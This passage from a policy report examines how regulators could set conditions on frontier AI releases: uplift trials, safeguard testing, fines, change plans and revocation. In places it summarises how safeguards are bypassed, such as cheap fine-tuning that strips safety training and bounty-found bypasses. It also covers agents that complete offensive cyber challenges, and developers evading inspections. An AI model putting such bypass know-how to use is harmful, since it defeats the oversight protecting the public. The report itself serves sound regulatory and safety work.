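The institute also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. These guesses are the best available way to relate laboratory results to the risk of an epidemic, although most respondents had misjudged the trial's result.

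### Why did the AI group fail?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found a cause other than missing hands-on skill, which many readers had concluded AI can't replace. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. Only 29 people in the group used a combination and a method that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

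The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Even so, the finding changes what a regulator should expect from the next model, because better AI can give better advice, though it may do little to make up for poor manual skills. A study condition should therefore require participants' conversations and notes as well as the final count.

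Lack of laboratory experience may be a weak defence against biological misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to it needs only foundational skills.

### Newer trials

The gap between people with and without AI is much larger on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. A regulator that had seen only that study would have expected a very different result in the laboratory.

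The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a large cybersecurity trial, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of them AI models from 2025 and asked everyone to carry out three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills, but most effects were not statistically significant.

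Half of the AI users in the RAND trial had requests refused, whereas Active Site turned the safety classifiers off for its trial. A regulator needs to know both what an ordinary customer can do, which a trial with safeguards shows, and what attackers would gain if the safeguards failed, which a trial without them shows.

RAND published its trial on May 28, after publicly available models had already made the result out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models work on a computer largely by themselves. The human participants had been given eight hours. Using models available in April 2026, the tool solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The retest had no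 human participants and the target systems had no active defenders, so it does not show that a novice could break into a well-run company. But a reassuring trial result can become outdated within months, so a regulator should repeat tests whenever better tools appear.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI helped experienced teams and left weaker ones worse off. The teams were not randomly assigned, so those with AI may have differed in other ways. But Anthropic also judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. METR warns that trials with expert teams will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success on a new problem is harder to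 define.

### When no difference is not good enough

A drug company whose trial gives an unclear result has failed to show that its drug works, but an AI developer with an unclear result can announce that its model gave attackers no significant help. A smaller trial makes that announcement more likely because it is more likely to give an unclear result.

The regulator should reverse this by setting the largest increase it will accept and requiring the trial to rule out anything larger. Drug researchers use this approach, called a non-inferiority design, to test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an old one. If the limit had been a doubling of the success rate, Active Site's trial would not have met it, because the confidence interval reached 2.62.

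Amazon's study shows how much the decision rule matters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some worked without the model, some had it from the start, and others wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

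The team defined meaningful help before collecting the data. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale. Both improvements also had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. The model's help met this standard only for radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

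A regulator could copy the sequence of testing, repairing and testing again before release. But the rule makes danger hard to find, because a model that greatly improved new plans but did little for revised ones would pass. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' ratings are still a surrogate measure, though a closer one than scores on exam questions.

### What a regulator could learn from real use

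Trials with volunteers can't show how often real customers get past the safeguards. For that, reviewers could sample conversations that the safeguards let through.

Suppose a model has a million such conversations in a month, and a second, more sensitive filter marks 10,000 of them as borderline. Reviewers read 1,000 of the borderline conversations and find 20 with dangerous help, which suggests about 200 among the 10,000. They also read 9,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. By the rule of three, there could be up to 330 dangerous conversations among those 990,000. Most of the uncertainty is in the conversations the filter didn't mark, so the sample must include them.

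This design measures what the safeguards miss, but it can't show whether anyone used the answers. Reviewers also have to draw their sample quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives 30 days as the default period for keeping customer data for safety monitoring, so little may be left to read after that.

A continuing bounty, which pays anyone who reports a new bypass, covers skilled attackers better. A valid report proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a month without reports is weak evidence that they can't, because bounty hunters may have lost interest or sold their discovery to someone who pays more. The developer could learn more from a month without reports by asking hunters to register and log their hours. If the typical time to find a serious bypass rose from 40 hours to 400, the safeguards would have become harder to beat, at least for those hunters.

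Anthropic sells the same model as both Fable and Mythos, but comparing incident rates between their customers could mislead. Only Mythos customers have been vetted, so a lower rate of misuse among them might reflect only the vetting. A fairer test would give a stricter classifier to a random half of the vetted customers, then compare misuse and blocked legitimate work between the two halves. Researchers could use this test to confirm what the stricter classifier achieves without giving anyone weaker protection than the approval already allows.

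Any comparison of misuse also needs a record of harm outside the developer's systems. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that connects AI misuse with malicious cyber activity. A regulator could begin to use it to check whether fewer bypasses mean fewer attacks.

Random checks remain useful even after a surrogate has a good record. Schultzberg points out that a company that releases changes based on test scores alone stops learning whether the scores still predict anything. He recommends choosing some changes at random for a full trial, including ones that would have passed. A regulator could do the same with models that easily pass their tests.

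### The timing problem

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so each of the first two was the latest version for less than three months. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, but the results came out six months later, and METR reports that the project needed a team of four for more than a year. Four frontier models launched while the trial was running. Confirming a cancer drug's benefit typically takes about three years, but the drug stays the same during that time.

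AI abilities change quickly enough for these delays to matter. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models have since beaten the faster trend. Even with a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year.

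A confirmatory study could cover a whole model family, so that a developer can't escape it by releasing a successor. If a trial finds that a model helps attackers, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably does too, so the result should apply to later models until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem. If the trial finds no help, a successor may still be quite different, as RAND discovered, so the result should apply only to models that are no more capable and have equally strong safeguards.

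The regulator could also make approval of a developer's next model depend on the study's results. A developer that wants to launch a new model every few months would then have a strong reason to finish the study on the old one. This works less well if the developer has no new model coming. It could also delay a safer replacement, so the regulator should make an exception for updates that only strengthen safeguards.

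Neither answer protects people while the study runs. A third is to start the study before release. Amazon's experience suggests this is feasible for studies of planning. Computer exercises that last hours could also be run before release if the organisers have already recruited participants. An eight-week laboratory trial is too long for the 30 days of the US framework, and testing an unfinished version would leave doubts about the final model.

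METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. It limits this proposal to releases that can be reversed and to periods when the risk between trials is tolerable. If a model is open-weight, or has abilities that could do irreparable harm in a few months, the study should finish before release. For other models, it is best to start the study before release and make the next expansion or approval depend on the results, with the family rule preventing evasion.

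### A model study condition

The approval for the hypothetical Kestrel model required only "a study of real misuse attempts". Sampled conversations could show how often the safeguards fail, and the developer should keep collecting them. A trial would show what attackers gain from using the model. The developer would have to meet the condition below before expanding access to Kestrel from 300 vetted organisations to the public.

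| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | With its public safeguards on, does Kestrel help people without security training complete attacks more often than AI models already on sale? |
| Sample | 400 paid volunteers, randomly divided between Kestrel and the best models public on the day of approval. An outside body runs the trial on isolated practice systems with active defenders |
| Threshold | The trial must show with 95% confidence that Kestrel raises the completion rate by less than 10 percentage points |
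| Deadline | Volunteers enrolled before the first customer gets access; results by the end of month three. A second trial, in which new volunteers may use any bypass then in circulation, is due with the renewal application |
| Consequence | **Pass:** public access may begin. **Unclear:** vetted customers only, while the trial adds volunteers for up to 60 days. **Increase of 10 points or more:** no public access until a repaired version passes. **Late:** no new customers and no application for a successor |

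If the model adds nothing and 20% of people complete the attacks in both groups, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of passing it. If the model adds 10 percentage points, that chance falls to 5%. The organisers would need a pilot to find exercises of the right difficulty. Active Site's tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed, while exercises that any AI agent can solve would produce near-perfect scores in both groups. The plan should also set a stricter confidence level for any second look at the data, because a developer that can keep adding volunteers gets extra chances to pass by luck.

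The choice of comparison will be controversial. If the regulator compared each new model with the one before it, successive nine-point increases could each meet the limit. The regulator should therefore compare Kestrel's successors with the same models for a fixed period, perhaps two years. If freely available models catch up during that period, the developer could fairly object that restricting its own product no longer protects anyone. The regulator could then update the comparison in a published decision.

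Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. Most of that cost was fixed, and METR notes that adding another model is straightforward once the organisers have recruited participants. Several developers could share a permanent trial, which would help the smaller ones most.

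## How would conditions be checked and enforced?

Kestrel's study condition would achieve little if nobody could tell whether the volunteers had enrolled on time, or if the developer could ignore a bad result and pay only a small fine. Outsiders can check some conditions much more easily than others. Three bills in the US Congress would provide for inspectors and penalties, but none had become law by early December 2026. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

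### Who would notice a breach?

| Condition | Main evidence | Who can see it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| User list with identity checks | Account, identity and payment records | The developer; inspectors who ask for files | A random check of accounts; a tester who signs up under a false name |
| Usage cap | Usage logs and computing bills | The developer; in part, its cloud supplier | Logs that do not match the bills; a test account that exceeds the cap |
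| Working safeguard | The results of attacks on it | Anyone with an account | Unannounced tests; outside researchers |
| Incident reports | Internal alerts and messages | The developer's staff | Whistleblowers, victims, other agencies, planted incidents |
| Study by a deadline | The study's report | The regulator; everyone, if there is a public register | The date passes |

Suppose Kestrel's developer has admitted 3,000 organisations, and 30 of them never passed the vetting. An inspector who checks the files of 300 organisations chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. But the developer supplies the list of organisations and may have left accounts off it. The inspector should therefore also check another record, such as payments or server logs, for accounts missing from the list. Neither check shows who is using an account. An employee of a vetted hospital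 can lend someone a password, and a vetted company can secretly resell its access.

If a developer rents its computers, an inspector could check its usage records against the cloud company's to see whether it is keeping to a usage cap. The cloud company's records show how much computing the developer bought, but usually not which model used it, so the comparison would reveal only a large discrepancy. A cap on each user is easier to check, because an inspector can open an account and try to exceed it. Users can get around such a cap by opening several accounts, so its effectiveness depends on the identity checks.

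Inspectors can test safeguards without asking for any records. If 300 varied attacks all fail, the inspectors can conclude with about 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. They should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise, because a developer that spotted the inspectors could strengthen its safeguards just for them. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

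The tests must also be run on the model that customers use. At approval, the regulator can record a hash of the model's weights, which is a short code calculated from the weights file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. A matching hash later shows that the stored file is the approved one, but inspectors still need access to the servers to confirm that the approved model is the one running.

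The duty to report incidents is the hardest to check because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Cruise's regulators learned about the dragging because other agencies had seen the video, and many AI incidents will have no such witnesses. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so a developer that does not look for incidents may never have to report any. An approval therefore needs to require developers to monitor for incidents as well as report them.

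The bill also lists only four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A bypass of the safeguards is not on the list, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report what Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. A regulator that wants bypasses reported has to require it in the terms of the approval.

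The regulator can test a developer's reporting by hiring testers to get past a safeguard and checking whether the developer reports it. If it doesn't, inspectors need to find out whether the staff missed the bypass or noticed it and kept quiet. The developer needs better monitoring if the staff missed it, but if they kept quiet, the regulator has reason to doubt everything else the developer has reported.

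Employees are the other main source of information. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other groups demanded compulsory independent audits, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" among their reasons (ARI, 2026). They also listed whistleblower protection among the measures Congress should consider.

If the regulator publishes a study's deadline, anyone can see when the study is overdue. A developer could still meet the deadline with a poor study, so the outside body that runs the study should send its enrolment figures and results directly to the regulator. The regulator also needs a penalty it is willing to use. The FDA had little trouble seeing that drug trials were late, but it lacked such a penalty.

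### Three bills and one law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the EU's AI Act, the only one of the four in force.

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a model's release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
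| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, introduced December 3 | The regulator must approve a model before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House proposal; sponsor's summary published November 19 | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Licensed verification organisations |
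| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers since August 2 | No approval before release; the Commission can demand limits, withdrawal or recall afterwards | The Commission, or experts it appoints |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in early December according to Targeted News Service, is the most natural fit for conditional approval. If the law forbids release without approval, the regulator can attach conditions to its approval, and the developer has a strong reason to supply the evidence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a precedent in Congress, a 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria, under a Department of Energy testing programme.

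The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, warns that this kind of approval requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, it would have to delay good models or approve models it had barely examined.

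The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in giving the government direct access to the evidence. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. They could see alerts, logs and failed tests that a developer might never send to an outside agency. The bill would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

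Inspectors who work beside the same people every day may come to see things as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and moves them to another site after at most seven years. An AI regulator would want a much shorter limit. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a more immediate problem that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest weakness. A developer that updated its model as often as Anthropic updated Fable in 2026 would release about seven versions in that time.

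### Conditions that companies write themselves

The July text of the FRONTIER Act instead requires developers in its "large" tier to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The tier covers companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Each year an independent auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework. A promise like the ones Anthropic made in its June blog post would become enforceable if the company put it in its framework.

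However, the company could also remove the promise. The July text requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of making an important change to its framework, but not to ask permission. The regulator would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would prevent the most serious weakening, but the company could still drop any promise that went beyond them. By contrast, a developer cannot change a condition in an approval on its own.

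Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version of the bill says this verifier would judge whether the company's measures keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, so an approval would need narrower questions, such as whether attackers succeed more often than a stated rate.

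The July text has several sensible rules for verifiers. Verifiers see unredacted records and must state in their reports any important limit on what the developer let them see. They report at least every six months, and each report goes to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. The regulator must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer ignored its advice.

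The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that lost one client could lose much of its income. The threat of losing its licence might not deter a verifier from being lax, because the clearest proof of a bad verdict would be a disaster, and a lax verifier might work for years without one. The regulator could reduce both problems by assigning verifiers to companies and repeating a random sample of the verifiers' tests.

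Supporters of private verifiers think competition will keep the verifiers' methods up to date. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and called for verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. That is a good argument for letting specialists design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them run the whole system, because there are only five or so companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent. Government staff could reasonably check user lists, safeguards and incident records, while private specialists do work that needs rare skills, such as biology trials.

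The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the outside verifiers. Targeted News Service reports that Representative Lori Trahan published a new summary on November 19 and promised the full text later. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for frontier models, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one.

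California already has a law, SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and the state can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, says California still has to strengthen its system of evaluators and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 has nevertheless inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

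Frontier developers may have to hire outside safety auditors before Congress acts. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given them until December 31 to do so.

### What the European Commission can already do

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. Developers of the most capable models must test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model, or have independent experts test it, using the developer's API or the source code. It can then require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the European market.

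The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information, up to the same maximum as for breaking the safety rules. This makes conditions much easier to check, because a developer can't gain by paying a small fine to hide evidence of a large breach.

Another of the Commission's powers resembles a conditional approval that begins after release. Before demanding action, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. If Anthropic had made its four June commitments in such a dialogue, the Commission could have bound Anthropic to any that reduced a serious risk in Europe. The binding version would also need deadlines and measurable results, which Anthropic's commitments lacked.

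### How much would a breach cost?

The July FRONTIER text sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for each day of a single violation is about 0.7% of its daily revenue. The penalty for operating without the yearly registration is $10,000 a day, or about six seconds of that developer's revenue.

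The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to continue for more than four years to incur a fine that large.

These percentages matter less than what the developer gains by breaking the condition. Suppose it opens a restricted model to the public early and its revenue rises by 10%, or $13.7 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take back about 7% of that, even if discovery were certain. With a 50% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $27 million a day to cancel the extra revenue. Computing costs would make the developer's extra profit smaller than its extra revenue, but the $1 million fine would cancel that profit only if it were below $1 million a day. The EU's $1.5 billion fine would cancel the extra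 revenue from a breach of up to about 110 days.

A fine of $1 million a day is a serious penalty for breaching other duties. After two days, it would exceed the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's trial. A developer might still prefer the fine if it expected a trial's result to keep a profitable model off the market.

For drug companies, the same fine would have exceeded everything Medicare and Medicaid spent on the average drug with a late confirmatory trial, which was about $700,000 a day. Yet a leading AI developer could treat this penalty, which the FDA lacked, as an operating cost.

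A flat maximum is also harsh on small companies. A developer that just meets the revenue threshold for the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier takes in about $46,000 a day, so the maximum fine is 22 times its daily revenue, though a court could impose less. Setting the maximum as a share of revenue, as the EU does, accounts better for differences in company size. But the EU's cap is never below €15 million, which would still be very heavy for such a company.

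Fines also depend on how officials count violations. Apart from the rule about days, the July text does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer admits 137 unvetted customers, it may have broken one condition once or 137 times. If officials count 137 violations, the maximum fine would equal the developer's entire daily revenue. The approval should settle this in advance, or the developer and the regulator will argue about it in court. Hawley's 2025 bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day instead of a maximum, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

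Under the July text, the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. For a very rich developer, a court order to comply is probably a stronger threat than the fine, because executives who ignore the order risk being held in contempt. But a court may take weeks or months to issue it.

### Deposits and blocked successors

A regulator could instead take a deposit at approval and return it when the developer finishes the required study. Suppose the deposit is 1% of annual revenue, or $500 million for the developer in the example. If the money would otherwise earn 8% a year, leaving it with the regulator costs the developer about $110,000 a day, which is little pressure to finish the study. The regulator should therefore keep part of the deposit for each day of delay. At $5 million a day, the developer would lose the whole deposit after 100 days.

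One advantage of a deposit over a fine of the same size is that the government already holds the money, so the company has to argue for its return. To collect a fine, the government may have to go to court and prove its case while the company keeps the money. The regulator should return the deposit when the study is complete and sound, whatever the result, because a refund that depended on a favourable result would give the developer an additional $500 million incentive to find one.

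Blocking a developer's next model until the developer meets an old duty, as Kestrel's study condition does, could be even more powerful. If the next model would raise the developer's revenue by 10%, a month's delay would cost it about $410 million, compared with $30 million in FRONTIER fines. The regulator would also avoid the main obstacle to withdrawing drugs, which was having to take something away from existing customers.

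Officials could also abuse this power by using a company's trivial breach to hold back its new model for political reasons. The approval should list the breaches that can block a successor, and an independent body should settle disputes within a few weeks. The list would include missed studies but not quarterly reports that arrive two days late.

Congress could build on the registration rule in the July FRONTIER text. Under that rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration, renewed every year. Registration currently requires names, addresses, owners and a fee. If Congress also required developers to have no overdue studies, registration would become a yearly check on every condition they had accepted. Congress would also have to raise the $10,000 penalty, or developers could simply operate without registering.

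Liability would help with a different set of breaches, those that cause harm. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, but that somebody still has to turn the principle into a workable legal standard. Liability would do little to enforce a study deadline, because an unfinished study does not injure anyone who could sue.

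### When the approved model changes

An approval covers a particular model with particular safeguards, and developers often change both. A developer might wait weeks to fix a flaw in its safeguards if every update needed a new approval, but if no update needed one, it could get approval for a cautious version and then sell a different one.

The July FRONTIER text draws the line at a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing the model's weights and adding a feature. The definition is somewhat circular, since a change is substantial if it needs an assessment, and the company's own framework describes how it decides that. The regulator would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Those criteria should include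 loosened safeguards and further training, because the definition covers only changes in deployment.

Substantially modifying a model also has mild consequences. The developer must publish a report on the changed model by the time it is released, but does not have to wait for anyone to read the report. Under a conditional approval, the developer would have to wait for a decision before releasing the changed model.

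The EU has different tests for changes to high-risk AI systems and changes to general-purpose models. A modification to a system in a high-risk use, such as hiring, is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the law or changes the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count. For general-purpose models, Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a developer's later versions as the same model if they come from the same large training run, so the developer's duties continue. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

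The one-third rule is easy to check but misses some of the most dangerous changes, because removing a safeguard takes very little computing power. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A rule based on computing power would not cover this change but might cover a harmless one that uses much more, such as teaching a model several new languages.

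The FDA has a better method for handling changes to medical devices that contain AI. The law that reformed accelerated approval in December 2022 also lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

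For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan would state which data the company will use, which tests it will run and how many strokes the new version must find. The company can release the new version only if it meets that standard. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, needs a fresh review.

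This method suits a frontier model's safeguards better than its training. A developer can describe in advance how it will repair a classifier, but often doesn't know what a new round of training will teach a model. The plan for Kestrel could therefore set a result that further training must not exceed and require a new approval if it does:

| Change to Kestrel | What the developer may do | When it must stop |
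|---|---|---|
| Repaired or stricter safeguard | Release it at once and send test results within seven days | If it blocks at least 2 percentage points more legitimate work, the developer and regulator review it within a week |
| Looser safeguard | Release it after the regulator accepts the test results | If attackers succeed more often than the approval allows |
| New tool, such as live internet access | Try it on test accounts, then with vetted customers for 30 days | If misuse exceeds the developer's forecast |
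| Further training | Release it if attack tests stay within 5% of the approved version's score | If the score is higher, Kestrel needs a new approval |
| Publication of the weights | Nothing under the plan | Always needs a new approval |

The developer may release a repair before the regulator has seen the test results, because waiting would leave the vulnerability open. The developer must still send the results, since a classifier retrained to stop one attack might let another through. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June also blocked more harmless programming work, so the plan tracks the effect on legitimate requests as well.

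The developer should compare each new version with the one the regulator approved, because monthly increases of 5% could compound to 80% in a year. Inspectors can use the hash of each version's weights to count the versions the developer has released and match each one to its test results.

A model can also become more dangerous when customers connect it to new tools, even if the developer changes nothing. The developer should therefore repeat the capability tests on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, with the best tools in use at the time.

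## How could an approval be revoked once people depend on the model?

Kestrel's developer may repair a safeguard at once, but it needs a new approval to publish the weights, because nobody could reverse publication. Revoking an approval raises a technical problem, whether anyone can still stop the model from running, and a political one, whether officials will take it away from people who rely on it. The technical problem doesn't depend on how many people use the model, because a closed model is easy to switch off and nobody can recall a published one.

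### What can be switched off?

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Where the model runs | Who has to act | Time to stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Hours | Answers, code and plans that users already have |
| A cloud company's platform | The cloud company | Hours to days | The same, plus any copy the cloud company keeps |
| A customer's or government's own hardware | The holder | Days, if the holder cooperates | Copies the holder keeps or has lost track of |
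| Anywhere, because the weights are public | Everyone with a copy | Never completely | Private copies and altered versions |

Many businesses buy access to a closed model through a cloud company, which runs it on its own machines. The approval should therefore bind the cloud company too, and require it to confirm, if the approval is revoked, that it has stopped running the model and deleted its copies.

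Some customers, such as defence agencies, run copies of a model on networks with no internet connection, so the developer cannot disable them remotely. A developer could encrypt these copies so that they work only with a key it renews every 14 days. After a revocation, a copy would keep running for seven days on average and 14 at most. But a hospital that accidentally missed a renewal would lose the model, and few governments would let a company hold the key to a military system. A regulator could instead forbid offline copies until the approval becomes permanent.

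Other models may also have been built from the revoked one. Under the July *FRONTIER Act*, an emergency order against a model would normally cover fine-tuned and merged versions of it, as well as models trained largely on its outputs after the order. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not an unrelated person who downloaded the published weights and worked independently.

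### What can a condition mean for open weights?

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for restricting AI models after release. The plan relies on somebody controlling access to the model, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

A regulator can enforce limits on the use of an open-weight model only until the weights are published. Before then, it can require the developer to offer the model through its own service, test it with the safeguards removed, and wait at a hold point. After publication, the regulator can still demand incident reports or block the developer's next model, but neither measure affects copies of the published weights.

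If the weights are published later, people can use the hosted model while the regulator watches what happens, and software makers can repair the flaws the model finds before attackers have copies of it. In the earlier worked example, the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model did 2,000 units of harm over ten months of full release. Suppose publishing the weights of a safe model adds 2 units of benefit a month beyond the hosted service. A six-month delay then loses an expected 0.9 × 6 × 2 = 10.8 units of benefit. If the delay reveals a share c of dangerous models, it prevents an expected 0.1 × c × 2,000 = 200c units of harm, so it is worthwhile if c is above 5.4%.

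Defenders of open models would dispute the figure of 2,000. If similar weights are already public, publishing another set might add only 100 units of harm, and the delay would do more harm than good even if it revealed every dangerous model. A national delay also binds only the developers who obey it, and foreign laboratories could still publish. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead.

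Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't match. Researchers can study how the model works, small firms can adapt it, and a hospital can keep patient records on its own computers. A hospital with its own copy also can't lose the model overnight in a dispute between a developer and a government. This argument for open weights became stronger in June 2026.

A hosted trial reveals little about what people will do once they have removed the safeguards, but the developer can remove them itself and test the model before release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it still fell short of the company's High risk level. Such tests are a better basis for a decision than a fixed waiting period for every model. They may be enough for a model that is weaker than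 ones already public, but a long delay or a refusal is easier to justify if the model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability.

### Responses short of revocation

For closed models, *Deployment Corrections* borrows from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. It describes restrictions on users, on how often they can use the model, on its abilities and on its uses, with shutdown as the last resort. A regulator could choose among similar responses:

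| Response | Suitable problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter safeguard | One known bypass | Blocks more legitimate work |
| Lower limits for each user | Attacks that need many attempts | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Fewer users | Misuse by people the developer cannot identify | Honest users lose access too |
| One function or tool switched off | Harm from a single ability | The dangerous ability may be hard to separate from useful ones |
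| Return to the previous model | A new version that behaves worse | The old model may have the same flaw |

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. It could do so because it still had the old version ready to run.

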